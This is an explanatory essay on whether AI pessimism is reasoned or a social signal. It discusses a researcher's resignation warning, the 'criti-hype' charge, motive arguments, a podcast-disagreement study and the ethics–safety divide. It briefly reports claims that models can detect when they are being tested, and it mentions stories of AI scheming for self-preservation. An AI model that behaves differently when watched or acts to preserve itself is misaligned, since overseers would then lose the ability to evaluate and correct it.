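# Is pessimism about AI a reasoned position or a social signal? How to tell, and how the debate splits into camps

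## What counts as AI pessimism, a reasoned position and a social signal

AI pessimism is the expectation that artificial intelligence will on balance do harm or disappoint. Pessimists expect quite different things, from human extinction to lost jobs to a technology that never earns back its cost. Critics often accuse them of posturing or of talking up the power of a product, rather than disputing the forecast. Pessimists in turn say that people who welcome AI have something to sell. These charges are about the speaker, and it takes some care to work out whether and how they bear on the forecast.

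A remark from September 2026 drew both kinds of response. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios.

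Coxon's criticism of AI labs can be read as an argument. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the safety work at Anthropic, and at OpenAI, where he had worked before, inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. A reader can ask for evidence on each of these points and reject one while accepting the others.

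What Coxon said can also be taken as a social signal, in which case its content matters less than what it tells people about him, for example that he has a conscience and has seen the industry from the inside. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour interpreted it as an advertisement for the whole industry, since a machine that could destroy everyone would also be worth a great deal of investment. He calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Coxon evidently expected this interpretation, since he denied that his words were marketing.

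### Forecast and temperament

"Pessimist" can describe what someone expects or how someone feels. AI pessimism is a belief about outcomes, so a cheerful person can hold it. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), answered Coxon's post by agreeing with it: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that Hubinger had reported this like "a fun little factoid", as if announcing that many Anthropic employees enjoy the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. The complaint may be fair, but it concerns Hubinger's tone, which doesn't change the forecast.

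People can expect a disaster and still try to prevent it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, and started a nonprofit to warn people about it. Someone else might put the chance below 1% and still despair, because the outcome would be so terrible and nothing seems to lower the risk. People use "pessimism" for views about how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be and whether anything can be done about it, but these are separate questions.

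The word "optimist" describes both a person who is hopeful by temperament and a person who merely thinks a bad outcome unlikely. Hopefulness is a good trait in a friend or colleague, and some of the credit for it goes to the forecast, so expecting AI to go well starts to sound like a virtue and expecting it to go badly like a character flaw. If one engineer puts a bridge's chance of collapse at one in ten and another puts it at one in a million, we don't judge their attitudes; we conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake about the bridge. Pessimists can get undeserved credit too, since some people take gloom as a sign of intelligence, a possibility that psychologists have tested by experiment.

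Hubinger's figure is compatible with a chance of nearly 90% that humanity survives the decade. He counts as a pessimist only if "on balance" in the definition covers how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. That seems the right reading, but it means that two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the outlook is bad.

### Four positions

A risk pessimist, such as Coxon or Hubinger, expects AI to become very capable and therefore dangerous. A capability sceptic thinks AI is weaker or less useful than its makers say. Seymour leans this way when he argues that a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He concludes that stories about AI scheming to preserve itself rest on a confusion. A present-harm critic objects mainly to harms AI is doing now, such as bias, lost work or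 the use of artists' material. An enthusiast expects the benefits to far outweigh the harms.

People can hold more than one of these positions at once. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and that they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. The first point makes Bender a capability sceptic, and the second makes her a present-harm critic. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces the remarks. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for work on the harms of AI, also holds both positions. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called today's systems "faulty, unreliable" and said claims about human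 extinction were overblown.

Nobody can consistently agree with both Coxon and Gebru about how powerful AI will be, yet both are called "anti-AI". Coxon's fear depends on systems that outstrip their makers, while Gebru objects that executives market ordinary defective software as superintelligent. On this question, risk pessimists are closer to enthusiasts, who also expect very capable systems but disagree with them about what those systems will do. The people involved seem to notice the mismatch. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists who fear extinction have so little to do with protesters who oppose data centres, the audience laughed. In Wennerberg's account, few people outside the extinction activists' small community take their predictions seriously. This is a single anecdote, but Marx has also written that the apocalypse stories exist to hype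 the companies' products.

Enthusiasm about AI is also easy to caricature. *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, concedes that new technologies almost always cause trouble: farming brought local overpopulation, industry brought pollution, and nuclear physics brought weapons that could end civilisation. It then asks how many of these technologies the reader would wish away. An enthusiast can therefore accept that a technology does harm and still judge that its benefits are greater. That judgement is open to the same tests as a pessimistic one.

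Other writers divide the field differently. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, split it into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. They proposed inferring each group's motives from its vocabulary, with "safety" marking one faction and "ethics" or "integrity" another. Vocabulary probably does show which circle a person belongs to, but it is a poor guide to what they predict, and the scheme has no separate place for people who think the technology does not work very well. The journalist Casey Newton used just two camps, one of which takes AI to be "real and dangerous". *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a post on the newsletter Disconnect, accused Newton of slandering sceptics with straw men. The exchange was heated partly because researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety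 have long quarrelled.

*A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, by a blogger who does not specialise in AI, sorts criticisms of AI by their assumptions. It puts "AI is empty hype" and "AI is scarily effective" under separate headings, and the blogger notes that the second is somewhat opposed to the first. More importantly, the blogger observes that both supporters and opponents of AI switch from one argument to another, sometimes to one with contrary assumptions, without changing their verdict. Someone who opposes AI first because it is useless and later because it is unstoppable may not hold that opinion because of either argument.

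### Reasons and signals

A reasoned position is an opinion that someone holds for stated reasons and that would change if those reasons failed. The second condition is harder to meet, since almost anyone can give reasons when asked. One of Coxon's stated reasons is the race between companies. If the leading developers made a binding, verifiable agreement to slow down, that reason would be much weaker, and his opinion would soften if it were a reasoned one. One post is not enough to tell whether it would. A reasoned position can also be wrong, because the reasons behind it may be bad.

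A social signal is a statement that someone makes at least partly for what it tells an audience about the speaker. Signalling is a property of statements and being reasoned is a property of opinions, so someone can state a reasoned opinion as a social signal. Someone who has read the trials and concluded that a vaccine works may still post a photograph of the plaster on their arm because their friends will approve, and this doesn't change the evidence from the trials. Seymour is hostile, but he accepts something close to this about AI, since he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". He objects to the effect of their words on investors and the public. This is a weaker charge than posing, because a warning can serve as an advertisement even if nobody meant it as one.

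In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal deserves belief, for the case of hiring. Suppose employers cannot tell which applicants are able. An able worker is worth 2 to them and any other worker 1. Schooling of length *y* costs an able worker *y*/2 and costs the others *y*, because they find it harder. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The able worker gains from studying if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. The less able worker does better not to study if 2 − *y\** is less than 1. Both hold whenever *y\** lies between 1 and 2, and a diploma then separates the two groups even if the school teaches nothing. The signal is credible because it costs more to fake than to send honestly. Anyone can announce "I am able" equally easily, so employers learn nothing from it.

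Resigning over AI safety usually takes more sacrifice than posting a warning about it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, though employees there must stay for six before their shares vest. Someone who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to give up those shares. Mills contrasts his case with that of researchers, particularly at Google, who also resigned over safety but after years of work and presumably with vested stock.

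But what Coxon gave up by resigning has to be weighed against what he gained. An audience of 115 million views is worth something to him whether or not he is sincere. He also still owns equity in OpenAI, which would gain value if Seymour is right that talk of doom makes AI companies worth more. The resignation is therefore strong evidence against one charge, that he was talking up Anthropic's shares for his own profit, and fairly good evidence that he means what he says. It is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, because people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

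### When motives matter

The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a belief because of where it came from. Why someone holds a belief does not settle whether it is true. Even if a tobacco company's rival acted purely out of greed in publishing the finding that cigarettes cause cancer, the finding would still be true.

Arguments in the AI debate often commit this fallacy, or at least invite it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That may be accurate history, but the danger could still be real. After Coxon resigned, some accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied by looking at the money on the other side, and pointed to industry insiders and political groups who were promoting those accounts' message.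 Johnston grants that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion. Journalists have good reason to ask who pays for a campaign, but a reader who concludes from the answer that AI is safe, or that it is not, commits the fallacy.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, addresses the motive charge directly and tries to show that it is false. He identifies three versions of the charge, in which the companies are hyping their products, distracting people from nearer harms, or seeking regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. (Gebru also speaks of regulatory capture, but means that the companies want to police themselves and so escape liability under existing law.) Alexander answers all three by pointing out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was already discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI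 existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad.

The dates are strong evidence against the claim that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. They are weaker evidence against the milder suggestion that commercial interest affects how loudly a company repeats a fear its founders already had. The survey shows that concern is common outside the companies, but it doesn't establish Alexander's claim that concern is as common outside them as inside, because he gives no matching figure for company staff.

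Motive matters when a listener has to take someone's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of some hidden danger inside a company, and an employee then reports one. If this employee would report a danger 90% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it does not, the report is nine times likelier in the first case, and the listener's estimate should rise to 50%. If the employee instead has a strong reason to sound the alarm regardless, and would do so 80% of the time when there is no danger, the same report should raise the estimate only to about 11%. Such a motive weakens the testimony as evidence, leaving the listener close to the original estimate. It does not make the testimony evidence for the opposite conclusion, although people who expose a motive often write as though it did.

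It helps to separate the parts of a remark that outsiders can check from the parts they can't. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them. Outside researchers with access to the models can check that, so his motives hardly matter. Outsiders mostly have to trust him about what his colleagues privately believe and whether the pressure to race has changed what happens inside the company. On those questions, it counts in his favour that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, because someone who only wanted applause would have been tempted to say he had.

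Hubinger's reply included another statement of this kind, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Because he works there, this looks like an admission against interest, which is usually the most credible kind of testimony. But Stanciuc described Hubinger's post as unprompted, while Seymour, in Jacobin, described it as officially sanctioned. They can't both be right, and the weight the admission deserves depends partly on which of them is.

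### Three kinds of polarisation

People readily accuse each other of having hidden motives when they already see each other as members of opposing camps. Commentators often call AI "polarising", by which they may mean any of three things. Opinion polarisation means that opinions move towards two opposite ends, leaving few people in the middle. For example, a town that was mostly lukewarm about AI might split into half who want a ban and half who want no rules at all. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side. Two teachers might favour the same policy on chatbots in class, but one uses AI, the other refuses to, and each thinks the other is a fool for it. Partisan sorting means that opinions on an issue line up with party membership, whether or not they become more extreme. For example, the number of voters who worry about AI might be the same as last year,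 but most of them now belong to one party.

The first step in judging a single opinion about AI, hopeful or gloomy, is to establish exactly what the speaker is claiming, because a capability sceptic and a risk pessimist need different evidence. The second is to ask whether the speaker would change their mind if the evidence changed. Whether an audience rewards the opinion comes third, since a listener can learn little from the reward if the speaker has already shown they can change their mind. The opinion can then be judged as a forecast, on its reasons and its record. Questions about groups are easier to answer after these questions about individuals. They include how whole populations come to divide over a technology, how far they have divided over AI, and whether it does any good to grant part of the other side's case.

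## Finding out whether the two sides are disputing the same claim

An economist says that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and a truck drivers' union says that AI will ruin its members. Both could be right, because the economist's claim is about the total number of jobs and the union's is about truck drivers. It is worth checking whether two claims conflict before comparing the evidence for them.

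A reader can check this by writing out each side's conclusion as a full sentence, replacing vague words with specifics such as which jobs, by when, and compared with what. The next step is to list each argument's premises and label them by type. Suppose a clerk argues that her bank branch will lose its staff to a chatbot. "The chatbot already answers half of our customers' questions" is a claim of fact. "In five years it will answer nearly all of them" is a forecast. "Banks cut staff when questions become cheap to answer" is a causal claim. "Going down to one day a week counts as losing your job" is a definition, and "A profitable bank shouldn't sack people to save a little more" is a value. If one person could hold both sides' conclusions without contradiction, the speakers may still resent each other's emphasis, but evidence for one conclusion is not automatically evidence against the other.

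### Conflicts on one podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025, revised September 2026) applies this procedure to a whole debate. It uses transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which guests talk for two or three hours, often about AI. The study covers 491 of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke the summary into conclusions and premises of the five types, including premises the guest had left unsaid but the argument needed. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and wrote the final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

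The models also labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about it. The same sentence could get opposite labels on different topics. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems being too capable, which is optimistic about extinction but pessimistic about reliability.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through thirty summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' output for the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they reviewed a later version of the output, accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, and found nothing fabricated. This is reassuring, although the improvement would be more convincing if the second round had used new summaries.

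For three topics, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and used the models to classify whether one speaker could hold both. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,182 pairs, after the researchers dropped 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82.0% of pairs on existential risk, 36.9% on jobs and 25.7% on human relationships.

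On jobs and relationships, then, an optimist and a pessimist usually had not contradicted each other. The researchers' catalogue of causal stories suggests why. Optimists say AI companions relieve the loneliness of people who lack human contact, while pessimists say companions replace human partners. Both can happen, to different people. The two views are harder to reconcile on extinction, because humanity either survives or doesn't.

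These rates may be slightly high, since the researchers tuned this test to miss as few disagreements as possible. When the models then searched for the specific premises that conflicted, they found none in 95 of the pairs they had labeled as conflicts. In one of these pairs, the economist Paul Krugman said that automation today is no different in kind from past shifts, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that talk of runaway AI distracts from problems such as job displacement.

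### Which premises collide

When the models found conflicting premises, they identified the root conflicts, which are those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. Most arguments contain many factual premises, so a raw count of roots by type would be misleading. Truong and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If four in ten premises are factual, then four in ten roots should be factual by chance.

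The table gives the actual percentage of roots, then the percentage expected by chance. The brackets hold the 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. The intervals are wide because the thousands of pairs came from fewer than 200 conclusions, and the researchers rightly resampled the conclusions rather than treating every pair as separate evidence.

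| Premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 19.0 vs 38.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) | 7.5 vs 33.8 (−32.8 to −21.1) | 6.9 vs 34.2 (−32.6 to −21.4) |
| Forecast | 25.7 vs 10.7 (+11.1 to +19.0) | 47.8 vs 18.9 (+18.4 to +40.2) | 10.7 vs 12.1 (−7.9 to +7.0) |
| Causal claim | 40.1 vs 28.6 (+6.4 to +16.9) | 37.8 vs 29.0 (+0.4 to +17.3) | 42.3 vs 24.0 (+3.3 to +33.5) |
| Definition | 4.0 vs 5.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) | 0.2 vs 2.5 (−4.0 to −0.7) | 10.4 vs 4.1 (−1.1 to +16.7) |
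| Value | 11.1 vs 16.6 (−7.9 to −2.7) | 6.7 vs 15.8 (−12.5 to −4.9) | 29.6 vs 25.6 (−8.8 to +17.2) |

In all three debates, people clash over facts much less often than expected by chance. On existential risk, forecasts and causal claims together make up about two thirds of the roots of disagreement. On jobs, forecasts alone make up nearly half, and people clash over causal claims more often than expected by chance, though that difference is only just significant.

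The data only partly support the researchers' view that the relationships debate is different in kind because it is about values and definitions instead of forecasts. Forecasts are no more prominent there than chance would predict, which fits their view. But the excess of values and definitions is not statistically significant, and causal claims are the largest source of conflict there too. With 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on the topic, only a very large effect would have been significant.

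On existential risk, the finding that people seldom clash over values holds only for root clashes, meaning those that don't depend on another clash. When the researchers counted every clash, values came up about as often as chance would predict (a difference of −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +2.2).

The remedy depends on which type of premise is in dispute. People can check forecasts as evidence comes in, and research can narrow a causal disagreement. But more data about chatbots will not settle what counts as a friend. For disputes about definitions and values, Truong and colleagues recommend translation, reframing or negotiation.

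### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, concluded on the podcast that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concluded that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument and 8 in Yampolskiy's. They also found seven clashes between the two arguments, two of which were factual. About half would be expected to be factual by chance, since 12 of the 23 premises are factual claims.

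They traced the conflict to three causes, one of which is a difference in forecasts. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, and to encounter malevolent people along the way.

Another source of the disagreement is causal. LeCun says that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them, whereas Yampolskiy says that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. The remaining source is factual and comes from the same point about second chances. LeCun observes that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, but Yampolskiy thinks we can't learn much about an unrecoverable mistake from a record of recoverable ones.

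According to the models, the other four clashes all depend on the forecast. One is over analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer by making it better, while Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

The forecasts probably aren't the root of the disagreement, though, because a system can improve gradually and still end up modifying itself, so one person could hold both. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the guardrails would hold. LeCun thinks they would, because making AI more useful also means making it more controllable. Yampolskiy thinks they would have to work without a single bug for a hundred years or more, which no complex software has ever done.

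A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view. The best crux here may be whether people would get the chance to repair a serious failure. If they would, the turbojet is a fair comparison and Yampolskiy is asking for a stricter standard than anyone needs. Otherwise, LeCun's appeal to history loses most of its force.

Truong and colleagues say this pair is not a clash of values, since both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Both men no doubt do, but the researchers added that premise themselves, because the models recorded no value premise in either argument.

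### Kuyda and Huberman

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika, an app for chatting with an AI companion. She argued that loneliness is a growing problem, that true connection requires being deeply seen and understood, and that conversational AI can make people feel that way. She reported that 80% of conversations make users feel better immediately. She concluded that such AI can meaningfully reduce loneliness and that, if its makers measure and optimise for this, no other tool could do it on the same scale.

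The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman expected AI personas to fill up dating platforms. He prefers real human interaction, thinks replacing it is undesirable, and was concerned about AI's growing presence in relationships.

Huberman does not contest Kuyda's measurements. The models found three clashes between them, all over values, which stem from disagreement about whether talking to an AI can be worth as much as talking to a person and whether the emotional benefits justify the substitution. Truong and colleagues think the underlying question is whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that Kuyda set out to measure. If they are right, a better survey would not settle the dispute, because even if Kuyda showed that 95% of users felt better, Huberman could still say that they had not connected with anybody.

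Kuyda's argument depends on what counts as connection. She defines it as being seen and understood, but she says only that AI can provide the feeling of being seen and understood. Someone who thinks connection requires a second person who actually understands you can accept all of her figures and still reject her conclusion.

Even so, Kuyda and Huberman may not have contradicted each other. One person could easily believe that a widower whom nobody visits may feel less lonely for talking to Replika, and that a dating site full of AI personas may still be a bad thing. The two would conflict if Kuyda had said that an AI companion is as good as a human one, or if Huberman had said that lonely people should do without AI companions, but neither statement appears in the models' lists of premises. This pair arguably belongs with the three quarters that do not conflict.

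### How far the podcast results reach

Fridman invites prominent people to his podcast, many of them from the technology industry, so his guests don't represent the public or even experts. They seldom talk about the concerns of present-harm critics. The models applied the label for existential risk 209 times, bias and discrimination 50 times, and intellectual property and creative rights 15 times. A study of illustrators and the companies that train image generators on their work might well find many more clashes over values.

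The guests were also not answering each other. A pair can include one remark from 2018 and another from 2026, and AI changed a great deal in between, so some of what counts as disagreement may only reflect when each guest spoke.

People's stated reasons may also differ from their private ones. The researchers assume that speakers try to be coherent, but not that they are sincere. Their results show where the arguments diverge, but that difference may not be why people hold their opinions.

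One objection is that speakers leave their values unsaid, so a study of transcripts will miss conflicts over them. Truong and colleagues reply that the models recovered unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises in their data. They also point to a months-long collaboration between forecasters with opposing views, which likewise traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models. This is a fair answer, but it relies on the study's models to infer the unstated premises correctly.

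Models also judged which conclusions and premises conflict, and the students did not check those thousands of decisions. All three models agreed on 86.4% of the pairs about existential risk, 75.7% about jobs and 73.1% about relationships, so the rate of conflict on relationships is less reliable than the rate on existential risk. The gap between those two rates is large and would probably remain even if many of the decisions were wrong.

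### The dispute after the pause letter

Present-harm critics and risk pessimists had their best-known quarrel in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not do this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

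Some of the angriest critics were researchers whose work the "AI pause" letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had written "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations deploying it now. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

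They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

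One demand is that labs should pause the training of larger models, and the other is that regulators should make companies open and accountable and protect their workers. One person can want both. The two groups were largely talking about different topics.

Each side also argued that the other was a distraction. Critics of doomsday talk gave two reasons in a *Nature* editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute. The first was that if people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, nations will race to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the argument for regulating them. The second was that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, said their letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

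The risk pessimist makes the opposite argument, that if AI could kill everyone and nobody would get a second try, a year of political attention spent on biased software is wasted. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a more dismissive form of this argument, in which people reject ethics research as "non-technical" or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same field until he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities "despise each other".

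Both charges of distraction are causal claims about attention, and both depend on the assumption that the amount of attention is fixed. That may be wrong, since someone frightened by one story about AI may become more willing to regulate AI in general. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing such claims empirically where possible. They also suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams, so that nobody has to settle the argument over priorities first.

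The most ambitious reply is that the concerns are compatible. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people must take broadly similar actions whether they fear extinction or lesser harms, and calls for a wide coalition. This works well for measures such as independent audits, which would serve both groups, but less well when money is short. A foundation with one grant must choose between a project on biased hiring software and one on detecting deceptive models, and the group it turns down will not feel part of a shared effort.

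The two fields appear to study some of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from capable systems. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The comparison used titles and abstracts, so it doesn't establish that researchers agree about these subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want people to map their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. They warn against the more comfortable option of attending the same conferences and talking past each other.

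Enthusiasts reach a third set of conclusions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one manifesto from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit of risk pessimists, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants governments to be able to halt development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and sees regulation as an obstacle. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends the right not to build harmful systems. MIRI and DAIR both disagree with Andreessen, and both would sometimes leave a system unbuilt, though they make very different forecasts.

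Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But a warning that says people can prevent a bad outcome is not fatalistic. One text per group is also weak evidence of what thousands of people think.

### Two conversations about journalism

The same mismatch occurs within professions. Caswell's *We need to bridge the fault line emerging in debates about AI* describes the 2025 International Journalism Festival in Perugia, where some panels taught newsrooms how to use AI and others condemned it in the harshest terms he had heard at any conference. One panel did both, and he compares it to two separate conversations shuffled together.

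Caswell calls the two groups the AI Vanguard and the AI Rearguard. On a Vanguard panel, a speaker predicted that audiences will move to AI because it is easier, even if it is not very accurate, so journalists must get there first. On another panel, a speaker said that AI companies "do not want journalists to exist" and doubted that anyone could work with them. A gloomy editor could believe both, because the first is a forecast about readers and the second is a claim about companies' motives. Caswell thinks he met such people, since many seemed to belong to the moderate Rearguard in public and the Vanguard in private, though he calls his sample "minute and highly biased".

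The groups would have something definite to disagree about if they discussed whether a particular newspaper should license its archive to a particular AI company. Caswell encourages this kind of discussion by asking both groups for specific proposals and better evidence. He says openly that he belongs to the Vanguard, and his account favors it. He suggests that the Rearguard's language is so raw because AI threatens their profession, which may be true but does not answer their claims. He also asks the Rearguard to acknowledge that audiences get real value from AI and are mostly not being manipulated, which is part of what they dispute.

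### Invented premises and invented agreement

People leave steps out when they argue, so anyone listing their premises has to fill the gaps and can easily add something the speaker never believed. In one example from the podcast study, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI will make society as a whole, and individuals, much richer, while the investor Ray Dalio said that automation produces gaps in wealth and opportunity. The models recorded a clash on the ground that Altman was implying broadly shared prosperity.

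Everyone can get richer while the income gap widens. If a cleaner's income rises from $20,000 to $30,000 and a software owner's from $1 million to $10 million, Altman and Dalio are both right. Their stated conclusions do conflict, since Altman concluded that the transition is no cause for concern and Dalio called it an emergency.

Opponents also attribute unstated premises to each other, which is less excusable than when the models did it. A risk pessimist may be told that she must believe chatbots are conscious, and an enthusiast that he must value profit above lives. The best safeguard is to ask the speaker. If that isn't possible, the next best is to add a premise only when the argument fails without it, and to choose the most modest one that makes the argument work.

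The opposite mistake, which tempts people who want to make peace, is to treat a real conflict as a misunderstanding. In a post that OODA Loop excerpts, Bender objected when commentators described AI ethics and AI safety as a "schism", because the word implies that the two were once a single whole. Bristow and colleagues are right that the two camps share more than the stereotypes suggest, but a critic who is told that she and her opponents want the same thing may reasonably conclude that nobody has listened to her.

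Two sides are disputing the same claim if, after they agree on definitions, one side affirms a statement that the other denies. Coxon and Gebru, for example, could agree about watermarks and working conditions and still contradict each other about how powerful AI will become.

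## Testing whether an opinion about AI would change with the evidence

Once it is clear what someone is claiming about AI, a listener can ask what would change their mind, then take away their main objection and see whether their opinion changes. Sometimes events remove the objection. For example, an illustrator might have refused to use image generators in 2022 because they drew hands with six fingers. If she now uses a newer generator that draws hands well, or at least objects less, her opinion depended partly on the fingers. If she objects just as strongly, it depended on something else.

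Someone whose opinion stays the same after an objection is answered may have another good reason for it. Suppose a translator is considering a translation program. She gives it 5 points for speed. Against it she counts 3 points for its errors, 2 for the company's unpaid use of her old translations and 4 for the work she will lose. Her objections total 9, so she says no. If the company fixes the errors, her objections still total 6, and she should still say no. If it also pays her for the translations, her objections total 4, and she should say yes.

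Nobody calculates this exactly, but the example shows why a listener learns very little from one refusal to change position. A person with several reasons looks like a person who invents a new reason whenever an old one fails. A listener can tell them apart by asking for all the reasons at the start. The same test applies to enthusiasts. A manager who buys a chatbot to save money, finds that it costs more, and then says he really wanted better service may have had both aims all along.

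### The questions about genetically modified food

The survey version of this test comes from research on "protected values", which people refuse to trade for money or other goods. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) used it in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*. They asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this." Another was that the practice should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The other two were that it is equally wrong however much of it is done, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it.

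The researchers classed people as absolutists if they opposed genetic modification (GM) and agreed with the "no matter how great" statement. They dropped 56 people who said they did not oppose GM but that it should be banned regardless. Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64%) opposed GM, and 366 of those (71%) were absolutists.

Some people say they would oppose a thing no matter how large its benefits or how small its harms. Researchers now call this absolutist answer consequence insensitivity. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin found that 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents gave it.

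In the American survey, absolutists also reported more disgust when they read about people eating GM food. They averaged 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence many opponents. They based this prediction on what people said about themselves, and the survey did not test whether such arguments changed anyone's mind.

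Another result from the same survey is a reason to interpret absolutist answers cautiously. Participants responded to the same statements about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 568 of 789 (72%) gave the absolutist answers. Few readers would conclude that most Americans have stopped thinking about fishing. People who agree that something is wrong "no matter how great the benefits" may often mean only that it is very wrong. Those who said this about fishing had probably not considered extreme cases, such as a famine that only those methods could end.

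### The moralisation of AI

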